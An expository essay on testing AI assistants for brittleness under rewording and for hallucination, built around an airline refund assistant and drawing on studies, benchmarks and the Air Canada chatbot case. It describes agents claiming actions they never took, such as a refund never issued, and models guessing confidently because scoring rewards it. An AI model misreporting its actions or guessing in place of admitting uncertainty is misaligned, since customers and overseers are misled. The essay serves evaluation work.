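Lastly, an agent may tell a customer "I have refunded your ticket" when it never called the refund tool. The tester can compare the message with the log of tool calls and the booking database, which serve as the reference world. Liu and colleagues also treat some actions as claims. In their example, a payment page has only a confirm button and a cancel button, and the agent tries to click a "submit" button that doesn't exist. They read the click as a claim that the button is there. That reading is debatable because the tester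 has to supply the claim, whereas in the refund example the agent states it outright.

### The Air Canada chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply late for the bereavement fare, and linked to an airline page that ruled out late applications. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule there. The Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. None of these elements depends on how the software composed the reply. The damages were the difference between the $1,630.36 Moffatt had paid for two flights and the $979.48 they would have cost at the reduced fare.

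Air Canada's chatbot probably did not hallucinate. National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Air Canada developed the chatbot before generative AI was available. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, suggests that it may have matched keywords to ready-made replies, one of which was wrong or out of date. If so, a person wrote the false sentence and the chatbot repeated it faithfully, much like a system that accurately summarises a false document, although the customer's loss was the same either way.

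### Why hallucinations arise

A language model can produce a false sentence that nobody wrote, whereas a chatbot with ready-made replies gives a false answer only if somebody wrote one or matched a reply to the wrong question. Kalai and three co-authors argue in the OpenAI paper that language models would produce such false sentences even if every sentence in the training data were true.

The argument concerns the base model, which has had its main training on a large body of text but no further training to make it a useful assistant. The paper compares generating valid text with recognising whether a given text is valid. Any language model can serve as a crude classifier for the second task, because it assigns a probability to every text and a tester can count a text as valid when that probability is above some threshold. The paper proves that if this classifier often errs, the model must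 also generate errors.

Every plausible text belongs either to a set *V* of valid texts or to a set *E* of errors, with sizes |*V*| and |*E*|. The training text has distribution *p* and is assumed to contain no errors. The base model generates text *x* with probability *p̂*(*x*). The generative error rate, err, is the probability that the model generates a text in *E*.

The recognition test draws half of its texts from *p* and half at random from *E*. The classifier accepts *x* as valid if *p̂*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*|. Its misclassification rate is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The bound is

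err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted texts.

To prove the bound, suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a share *a* of the errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates them with a total probability of at least *a*. Suppose the classifier also wrongly rejects valid texts that make up a share *b* of the training distribution. The model then gives the rejected texts a total probability of at least *b* − δ. Valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because each rejected text has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, so rejected errors account for at least *b* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ. Adding the accepted errors gives err ≥ *a* +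 *b* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ. The factor of two arises because each kind of text makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is (*a* + *b*)/2.

Recognition is hard when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. Nothing about a person's name predicts the date, so a model can't work out a birthday that was missing from its training data. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". In the version of the bound for questions, the correction |*V*|/|*E*| therefore becomes 2/364, or about 0.5%.

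The remaining quantity is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of birthday statements, *N*. Suppose that out of ten statements, five give Einstein's birthday, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different person who appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. According to an estimator that Alan Turing devised, the singleton rate is also roughly the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about somebody new. If the model names a date for that person, it will almost always be wrong. So if the singleton rate is 20%, the model can be expected to give wrong dates on at least about 20% of birthday questions, provided the questions come in the same mix as the training data.

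For facts of this kind, the paper proves that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With 100 million birthday statements, a singleton rate of 20% and δ equal to zero, the right-hand side is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With one million statements it is only about 8%, so the 20% figure holds for very large bodies of text. The number of people who appear once is used to estimate how many others are missing. The errors don't fall mainly on the people who appear once, since the model may have memorised their birthdays.

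A model can also hallucinate when the question contains all the information it needs. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

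The bound assumes that the training text is free of errors and that δ is small. Real training data contains falsehoods that a model can repeat, so relaxing the first assumption should raise the error rate. The second assumption matters more. It is reasonable for base models, since a model that gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability could fit its training data better by rescaling. Later training can make δ larger. OpenAI's published charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and less so afterward.

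A system can escape the bound by abstaining. The paper describes a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never makes an error, but it matches ordinary text so poorly that its δ is large and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. The paper concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and attributes its persistence in finished products largely to scoring that rewards guesses. The birthday calculation concerns facts that the model has to recall, so it is little help in predicting how often an assistant will misread a refund policy in its own prompt.

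A system that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones has to withhold some right answers when it abstains to avoid errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose stated confidence was accurate on average. To reduce its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Liu and colleagues point out that abstaining also doesn't supply missing information. An agent that fails to detect the "submit" button on a payment page can admit that it is stuck, but the payment still doesn't go through.

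## How the two failures differ and where they overlap

An assistant that abstains when it lacks information will invent fewer refund rules, but it may still give different answers to two customers in the same situation. A test for invented rules can miss this inconsistency. Comparing the assistant's answers to reworded questions can reveal it, but may not catch an invented rule.

### The argument for separate tests

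One of the argument's two premises is that brittleness and hallucination are different kinds of failure. Brittleness is a relation between responses to several cases, so testers cannot detect it from a single reply. They can detect hallucination by checking one response against a reference, so one transcript is enough to find the invented medical waiver rule.

The other premise is that each failure can occur without the other. Suppose the airline's booking software also reads the assistant's replies. It needs them in JSON, a text format that puts each piece of information in a named field, such as "refundable": false. A customer who bought a Saver ticket last week asks for a refund in several wordings:

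| | Every statement agrees with the policy | Some statement has no basis in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | The assistant correctly says no, in valid JSON, under every wording | The assistant cites the same waiver rule under every wording |
| **Unstable** | The assistant always says no, but under some wordings the JSON is broken | The assistant cites the waiver rule only under some wordings |

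An assistant that cites the waiver rule to everybody isn't brittle on this question, because it handles every wording incorrectly. If an assistant breaks the JSON, it has told the customer nothing false, but the software can't process the reply.

A test built for one failure can pass a system that has the other. Suppose the airline writes 100 refund questions in five wordings each. For ten questions, Assistant A cites the invented waiver rule in all five replies, and it answers the rest correctly. A test that only compares the five replies with each other gives it a perfect score, although 50 of its 500 replies contain the invented rule. Assistant B invents nothing, but it returns broken JSON for one wording of every question. It passes a check of its statements against the policy, although no question works in all five wordings.

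The airline can make both measurements with one set of questions, by checking all 500 replies against the policy and comparing them within each group of five. The table shows only which combinations of the two failures are possible, not whether they occur in real systems. One measurement would be enough if real systems never invented the same thing consistently and were never brittle without saying something false.

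### Correct answers in a broken format

Real systems sometimes fail on a reworded question without inventing anything. *The Wording Effect* (2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The question asks for the total thickness of four books, and the answer is 188 mm however the problem is worded. Given a version with the sentences rearranged, the model Phi-4 replies that there is not enough information. Phi-4 hasn't made up a measurement, though a strict tester could call its reply a false claim about the problem.

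Format failures are a cleaner case. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, a 2026 workshop paper, gave eight open models 4,000 short news articles to sort into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON with the category, a supporting phrase copied from the article, and three shorter copied phrases. The researchers worded this instruction in four ways, with the same requirements each time, and ran each version three times. The results for four of the models show how much they differed:

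| Model | Readable JSON, original instruction | Readable JSON, worst rewording | Same category under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 30.9% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 82.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2% | 14.1% | 35.4% |

Qwen2.5 almost always chose the same category, but after the worst rewording a program could read fewer than a third of its replies. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the drop, because when the researchers ran the original instruction three times, either all three replies contained readable JSON or none did for 98.4% of articles. Olmo-3 is a less clear case, since its categories changed along with its format, and they also changed often when the instruction stayed the same.

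The study also has a stricter measure, which counts a reply as valid only if it meets every requirement. This measure mixes the two failures, because a reply whose "copied" phrase doesn't appear in the article both breaks the instruction and misquotes its source, which is a faithfulness hallucination. The share of replies with readable JSON avoids this problem but may have another. The researchers capped replies at 150 tokens, so a model that opened with a chatty sentence could have reached the limit before it finished the JSON.

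Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, found a related failure at temperature zero. They wrote five variants of each of 150 requests and tested five compact models from 2025. When the original request called for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered the variants in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the replies to these variants contained the correct label as a whole word.

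The other 78% of replies are hard to interpret because a grader that looks for an exact match can't distinguish wrong answers from right answers in different words. Some variants may also have dropped the request for a bare label, in which case a model that answered in a full sentence broke no instruction.

Most of these are small models, but larger commercial products can have the same fault. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compares layouts of the same instructions. With 80 instructions, Google's Gemini Flash scored 10.7 percentage points lower on instruction-following with prose than with a plain layout, and 15.0 points lower with a table. Claude Haiku and Qwen 27B stayed within about 2.5 points. Many of the affected Gemini replies contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the instructions.

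Before attributing lower accuracy to the format, a tester has to rule out the length of the prompt, because a request for JSON usually comes with a long description of the fields. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), which uses maths problems, controls for length with a prose prompt that asks for the same steps without any fixed format. The prose prompt has 1,280 characters, compared with 1,774 for the JSON prompt and 82 for a minimal one. If accuracy is lower with the JSON prompt than with the detailed prose prompt, the format is more likely to be the cause than the length.

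### Fabricated citations

The failures overlap when a system invents something on one occasion but not on another. Scholarly references are useful for testing this because a tester can check whether a cited paper exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for references on about 100 topics in four academic fields and checked the resulting 69,557 citations against three databases. None of the models used a search tool, and all were small or mid-sized.

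About 42% of the citations had no confirmed match, ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser calls all the unmatched citations hallucinated, which overstates how much the models made up. More than half of them (58.3%) only narrowly missed the threshold for a match, and when another model with web search checked 75 of these near misses, it found that 71 were real. If all the near misses count as real, the unmatched share falls to about 17%. Citations that resembled no known publication made up 6% of the unmatched group, or about 2.5% of all citations.

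Naser also ran each request three times. Of the citations that appeared in only one run, 28.6% had a confirmed match, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two. So the same request, with identical wording, often produced a doubtful reference on one run and not on the next, which is the simplest form of overlap between brittleness and hallucination.

Naser goes further and concludes that the prompt induces fabrication, which is therefore not an intrinsic tendency of the models. The main evidence is a control condition in which the models gave no references in 3,030 replies. According to the paper, nobody asked for references in this condition, but the control prompts in its appendix included an instruction not to cite specific papers. The models followed that instruction, so the result doesn't show what they do when a prompt neither requests nor forbids references.

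Asking for references may cause a model to invent citations, or it may only reveal an existing tendency to do so. A control prompt that doesn't ask for references would do little to settle which, because a reply without citations can't contain a false one.

Another comparison does show that fabrication depends on what the prompt asks for. When Naser asked for recent advances, 74.1% of citations had no confirmed match, compared with 55.0% for requests for the most influential papers. Every model did worse on the recent ones. (Both figures are above the overall 42%, probably because the overall figure includes prompts that supplied a list of real papers to choose from.)

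These two requests aren't rewordings of each other, since they have different correct answers. Naser's explanation is that recent papers appear less often in training data. That would make the request for recent papers harder, but doing worse on a harder request isn't brittleness. Both requests also required the model to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers it was confident existed. A model that could confidently cite only five papers couldn't follow both instructions.

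To find out whether fabrication depends on wording, a researcher would have to phrase one request in several ways, run each version repeatedly, and compare the results. The airline could do this with "Which rule says so?", "Where is that written down?" and similar questions, which invite the assistant to cite a clause.

### Hallucination and ordinary error

For short factual questions, hallucination is nearly the same thing as error, so counting wrong answers mostly captures it. If a system confidently names the wrong winner of an award, that answer is both an error and a hallucination.

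The two failures can also occur separately. In one of Maiti and Chowdhury's examples, Qwen2.5 correctly filed an article under sports but left out the brackets that JSON requires around a list. This formatting error would remain even if every phrase in the list were an exact quotation. Conversely, a model can correctly refuse a request but cite a section of the airline's conditions that does not exist. A count of wrong answers does not include this reply unless the tester marks a reply wrong for any false statement in it. Applying that rule requires checking each statement against the conditions, so the error count then includes a hallucination test.

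The word "error" also covers mistakes that affect the user differently. A reader can usually find a real paper from a slightly garbled title, but may search for hours for one that doesn't exist.

Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, argue that existing hallucination tests measure only correctness, so they can't separate errors that persist across prompts from errors that come and go. They report inconsistency of more than 50% on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a test of medical hallucination. If the airline's assistant cites the waiver rule to everyone, many customers will rely on it, but staff can reproduce the fault and fix it. If the rule appears only with certain wordings, it misleads fewer people, but staff may not find it when they type the question themselves.

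### Instability as a sign of hallucination

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, reject the distinction altogether by defining hallucination as instability under rewording. Their measure takes *k* paraphrases of a prompt, with the model choosing its most probable token at every step so that sampling plays no part:

PC@*k* = (number of paraphrases that receive the most common answer) / *k*

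They applied it to a very small Qwen model. When they asked for the largest planet, its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and it scored 0.20. They then compressed the model by removing about a third of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The compressed version gave the same reply six times, that the largest planet is the sun, and scored 0.60.

Flouro and Chadwick acknowledge that stable answers can be wrong. They class such answers as "incorrectness" and recommend reporting accuracy alongside their score. (Their work comes from SparseTech, which has a patent pending and an interest in the compression method they recommend.) Under their definition, an assistant that cites the waiver rule to every customer isn't hallucinating. The airline would still have to find the rule, and couldn't do so by comparing the assistant's replies with each other.

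Invented content tends to vary from one answer to the next. A model that had not learned Adam Kalai's birthday gave three different dates for it, and in Naser's study, citations that appeared only once were far less likely to be real than repeated ones. Some detectors use this variation to flag doubtful answers.

Some hallucinations recur. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers install by name. The 2026 models in the study named non-existent packages at rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The model with the lowest rate did so 1,098 times but used only 605 different names. An attacker can register such a name and wait for programmers to install the code published under it. The study found that someone had already done this with malware at least once.

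Correct answers can be unstable too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures instability under paraphrase separately for questions that a model first got right and those it first got wrong. For GPT-4o, 14.0% of the questions it got right were unstable, compared with 20.0% of those it got wrong. Llama-3 8B showed the opposite pattern, with 57.1% of the questions it got right unstable, compared with 20.4% of those it got wrong. It answered only 30% of the original questions correctly, and perhaps many of those answers were lucky guesses that changed when the question was reworded.

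### A common cause

A sceptic might accept the distinction but expect it to stop mattering. On this view, both failures occur because the model has learned too little that carries over to new cases (weak generalisation), and both will disappear together as models improve.

Some improvements probably help with both failures. A model with a poor grasp of the refund policy may misread an unusual wording and then invent a rule to fill the gap. A better grasp of the policy would prevent both errors. Newer models can also fabricate much less. In Naser's audit, the share of unmatched citations fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini.

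However, it rose over one generation of Anthropic's small models, from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Naser can't explain the increase, which is smaller (19.2% to 22.8%) if the narrow misses count as real.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) separates wrong answers that change when a model answers the same question again from wrong answers that stay the same. The changeable ones became much rarer as models grew, while the repeated ones stayed about as common or became more so. If that pattern holds for newer models, repeated runs will expose a smaller share of their errors, and catching the rest will require comparing answers with the facts.

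A remedy for one failure can also make the other worse. Retrieval, a common defence against hallucination, looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Ganesh and Shokri found that it helps but can introduce new inconsistencies. At the airline, a question about a "refund" and one about "money back" might bring up different pages of the policy.

Generalisation should help an assistant recognise "call off my trip" as a cancellation, but it can't supply an arbitrary fact that wasn't in its training data, such as a stranger's birthday. Refund rules are partly arbitrary too. Nothing about a cheap ticket implies that its refund window is 24 hours rather than 48, so the assistant has to read the number in the policy or say that it doesn't have the answer.

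## Why an accuracy score can miss both

Accuracy is an average over items. If a small change makes the assistant get some questions wrong and others right, the gains and losses cancel, and the score doesn't show the brittleness. Accuracy also scores both a wrong answer and an abstention as zero, so an assistant that invents a refund window scores no worse than one that says it doesn't have the answer.

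### Flips that cancel out

Suppose the airline's testers send the assistant 100 refund questions, and it answers 80 correctly. They send the questions again, this time with a paragraph about the customer's holiday plans in front of each one. The paragraph has no bearing on the refund. The assistant again answers 80 correctly:

| | Correct with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
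| **Correct without it** | 70 | 10 |
| **Wrong without it** | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, although 20 of the 100 outcomes flipped. If the assistant loses *b* correct answers and gains *c* over *n* items, then

change in accuracy = (*c* − *b*)/*n*

flip rate = (*b* + *c*)/*n*

Here the change in accuracy is zero and the flip rate is 20%. The ten gains are also a sign of brittleness, because on those questions the assistant answers incorrectly when a customer asks plainly and correctly when the customer mentions a holiday first.

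High accuracy limits how many flips can go unseen. Every lost item is wrong in the second run, and every gained item was wrong in the first. If each run gets 20 of 100 items wrong, there can be at most 20 losses and 20 gains. The flip rate can therefore reach 40% when both runs score 80%, but only 16% when both score 92%.

For weak models, a steady accuracy score is poor evidence of steady answers. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports the accuracy of nine open models on original and paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Falcon-7B got 25.9% of the originals right, and 25.7% and 26.4% under two methods of paraphrasing. MMLU has four options per question, so a program that picked at random would also score near 25% each time, even though about 37.5% of its answers would switch between right and wrong from one run to the next (2 × 0.25 ×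 0.75). Gemma3-12B, the best of the nine, scored 56.7% on the originals, and 55.5% and 54.3% on the paraphrases. The paper also shows that particular kinds of rewording changed Gemma3-12B's answers to individual questions.

### Nonsense in front of the question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this kind of cancellation in eight commercial and open models. They put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense in front of questions from four benchmarks. The nonsense was random strings of three to eight letters, excluding common English words, so it was very unlikely to contain a hint. Each model answered each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it (twice with each of ten passages). They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, or used the lowest setting if it couldn't be turned off.

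For question *i*, let Δᵢ be the share of correct runs with the nonsense minus the share without it. Over *N* questions,

change in accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ Δᵢ

instability = (1/*N*) × Σ |Δᵢ|

The bars around Δᵢ remove the minus sign from losses, so gains and losses add up instead of cancelling. A third measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop among the tenth of the questions with the largest drops.

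On a ten-question test, a model's success rate could fall from 90% to 50% on one question, rise from 40% to 80% on another, and stay the same on the other eight. Its overall accuracy wouldn't change, but the instability would be 8 points and the worst-tail degradation would be 40 points.

Some of this would appear by chance even if the nonsense had no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by resampling the runs without nonsense, and subtracted it from the instability and worst-tail figures. These are the results for six of the models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with all figures in percentage points except the first column:

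| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case because its accuracy did not change, yet its success rate fell by about 20 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. The instability figure is an average shift in the chance of success, not the share of questions that flipped. That chance hardly changed on most questions, and about 88% of the total shift came from the tenth that improved most and the tenth that worsened most.

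Accuracy can also rise overall while falling sharply on some questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the nonsense raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 8.5 points but lowered its success rate on the worst-hit tenth of questions by 21.5 points.

GPT-5.4's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, changed by only 0.4 points, which hid both brittleness and hallucination. Zhang and colleagues had a language model examine the questions on which GPT-5.4's success rate had changed by more than 20 points. It classed 96% of the new errors and 98% of the errors that had disappeared as wrong facts. So the nonsense caused some hallucinations and removed others.

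The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' shifts was 0.00, so a list of questions that are fragile for one model doesn't help identify those that are fragile for another. An airline that replaces the model behind its assistant would have to run the comparison again. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to shift than clear ones. Questions on which the model was initially unsure tended to shift more, but the link was modest, and initial uncertainty didn't predict whether the model would do better or worse.

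Random letters are an artificial test, so Zhang and colleagues also put other material in front of the questions for GPT-5.4, including web pages and a history of 20 unrelated questions the model had already answered. All of it caused instability, and the question history caused the most. The question history is also the closest to the airline's situation, because a customer may ask about baggage and seats before getting to the refund.

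Ten tokens of nonsense were enough to cause some instability, and longer passages generally caused more, though for GPT-5.5 the worst-tail figure levelled off after 100 tokens. The questions that shifted with ten tokens were mostly different from those that shifted with 10,000.

Reasoning before answering reduced the instability considerably. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro dropped from 19.7 to 6.4 points. On SimpleQA Verified, which requires less reasoning, it dropped only from 11.8 to 7.6. For GPT-5.4, even a low reasoning setting removed much of the instability, but going from medium to high did not further improve the worst tail. Many products run with reasoning on, so the figures in the table probably overstate the instability their users would see.

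Further training can raise both accuracy and instability. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B, which its developer trained further to follow requests, scored 78.5% on MMLU, compared with 58.5% for the base model. The nonsense changed the tuned model's accuracy by only 0.1 points, but its worst-tail degradation was 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the base model.

### One wording of each question

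Zhang's team had two scores to compare, one with the nonsense and one without. Most benchmarks ask each question in only one wording, so they produce a single score that includes any advantage or disadvantage from that wording.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured this by building many versions of a benchmark from different combinations of paraphrases, such as the first paraphrase of question 1 with the third paraphrase of question 2. It then checked whether a model's score on the original wording fell within the middle half of its scores on these versions. On MMLU, 28 models scored above that range on the original wording, five scored within it and one scored below it.

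If the original wording were just another paraphrase, roughly half of the 34 models should have landed inside the range, with the rest split evenly above and below. The actual split was 28 to one. Memorisation could explain this, as could poor paraphrases, since a clumsy question is harder to answer. Fewer models favoured the original wording on newer benchmarks than on older ones, which fits memorisation better because older questions have had longer to get into training data.

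The wording of the answer options also affects the score. Testers often score a multiple-choice question without having the model write anything. Instead, they compute the probability the model gives each option's text and count the most probable option as its answer. A correct option with unusual wording can then get a lower probability than a wrong option with familiar wording.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests a method called ParaEval, which scores each answer option by its most probable paraphrase. The researchers gave four open models, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, the same questions in English and Spanish. Under standard scoring, accuracy on a set of school science questions differed between the languages by 3.0 to 7.3 points. ParaEval narrowed the gaps, usually by lowering the higher score and raising the lower one, so part of the apparent difference in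 knowledge came from phrasing.

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, looked for signs that models had memorised questions from ARC, a school science benchmark with an easier and a harder part. He tested two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on about 300 questions from each part. Each model reworded the questions for the other, so neither answered questions reworded in its own style. The answer options stayed the same, and the models answered at temperature zero.

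Accuracy fell in all four comparisons. Mistral went from 84% to 74% on the easier part and from 75% to 69% on the harder one. Qwen went from 90% to 84% and from 89% to 83%. A drop of ten points on 300 questions means at least 30 answers went from right to wrong. The true number must be higher, because some answers also went from wrong to right, but Navarro Carranza doesn't report how many.

These drops are consistent with models having memorised the questions, but they don't prove it. Navarro Carranza did not check whether the questions were in the training data. Some of the paraphrases he inspected added or left out information, which would lower accuracy even for a model that had memorised nothing. On the other hand, the test used the original question when a paraphrase kept failing the automatic checks, which would make the drop look smaller than it was. A cleaner experiment would reword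 both the public questions and newly written ones of the same difficulty. If memorisation is the cause, accuracy should fall more on the public questions.

### Why guessing pays

Accuracy hides hallucination even when each question is asked in only one wording and run only once. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Guessing therefore never scores worse on average than abstaining, and it scores better whenever *p* is above zero.

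A model that always guesses can score higher on accuracy than one that always says "I don't know." If both are asked for 3,650 birthdays that they have no information about, the guesser will get about ten right and state about 3,640 false dates, while the other will get none right and state no false dates.

OpenAI's paper on hallucination, which also contains the proof about base models, uses this argument to explain why hallucinations persist after a developer tries to train them away. Developers compare versions of a model by their benchmark scores, so they are likely to prefer a version that guesses. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still can't lower its score when the search finds no answer.

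The arithmetic is correct, but its effect on real models is less certain. The paper doesn't compare models trained under different scoring rules, so it doesn't show how much hallucination the rules account for. OpenAI's accompanying article also says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

The incentive is widespread. The OpenAI paper examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025, and nine graded responses as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, a test of software repair. The exception was WildBench, where a judge model rates responses from 1 to 10. Even there, according to the paper, an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

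In OpenAI's 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. So o4-mini attempted 51 more questions per hundred and got two more right. Gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

Newer models show the same pattern at higher accuracy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. That score and its published hallucination rate imply that it answered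 about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Accuracy alone puts Claude Fable nine points ahead, even though it gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

An earlier pair of Google models is a closer match to OpenAI's because their accuracy was almost equal. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, and Gemini 3.1 Pro an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33. The share of wrong answers, which is accuracy minus the net score, fell from about 40% to 22%, but someone who followed only accuracy would have seen a slight decline in performance.

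### Penalties for wrong answers

An obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence *t*, the tester sets *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

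*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

If the threshold is 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. At 0.75 it costs 3 points, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (OpenAI's 2025 preprint prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

School examiners have long used such rules. On a five-option question, for example, deducting a quarter of a point for a wrong answer makes a blind guess worth nothing on average. OpenAI's paper lists several national exams that penalise wrong answers or once did, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

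With these penalties, the two models from the SimpleQA comparison score as follows per 100 questions:

| Model | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |

Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order and puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, because o4-mini gave two more correct answers but 49 more wrong ones. All four penalised scores are also below zero, so either model would have scored higher by declining every question.

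That comparison is slightly unfair because the models were not told about any penalty before they answered. OpenAI's paper proposes stating the rule in each question's instructions, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident and giving the penalty for a mistake. Testers can repeat the test with different thresholds. A model with well-calibrated confidence should abstain more as the threshold rises and make fewer errors when it does answer. A model that abstains equally often at every threshold is probably ignoring the instruction.

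The paper also recommends that established benchmarks adopt such rules, arguing that a separate hallucination test will have little influence as long as the main leaderboards reward guesses. This claim about developers' behavior is plausible, though AA-Omniscience shows that a separate test can at least make the difference between models public.

### False claims around a correct answer

A penalty applies only to responses that the grader marks as wrong. A response on SimpleQA could correctly name Michio Sugeno as the winner of the Rosenblatt Award and then invent a quotation from his acceptance speech. The judge model can compare the response only with the reference answer, so it marks the response as correct and no penalty applies.

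The problem grows with the length of the response, because a letter explaining a refund decision might contain a dozen extra claims, while a one-word answer has no room for any.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 is a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey. Agents complete 120 legal tasks, and judges grade the work against a list of criteria and check it against the documents supplied with the task. Work that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

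This rule catches what a short reference answer misses, but it treats one serious fabrication and ten the same way. OpenAI's paper suggests that, for long texts, counting errors would be a more natural way to measure degrees of hallucination. The rule also makes the grade depend on a judgement about which false statements are material.

### Would perfect accuracy be enough?

Someone might object that this matters only because current systems make mistakes. If a system answered every question correctly, an accuracy score would have no errors from brittleness or hallucination to miss.

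OpenAI replies that accuracy will never reach 100% on real questions, because some are ambiguous or lack the information anyone would need to answer them. Whether this limits a test's accuracy score depends on how the test treats such questions. If a customer asks whether next month's flight will be on time, the correct response is that nobody can know yet. The airline can include that question in its test with that response as the reference answer, and an honest assistant then gets full marks for it.

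A more basic weakness of the objection is that a perfect score on 500 items covers only those 500 wordings and the parts of each response that the grader checked. The assistant may still fail when the next customer phrases the question differently. Perfect accuracy would rule out both failures if the test included every wording that customers use and graders checked every claim, but no test of an assistant that accepts free text can include every wording.

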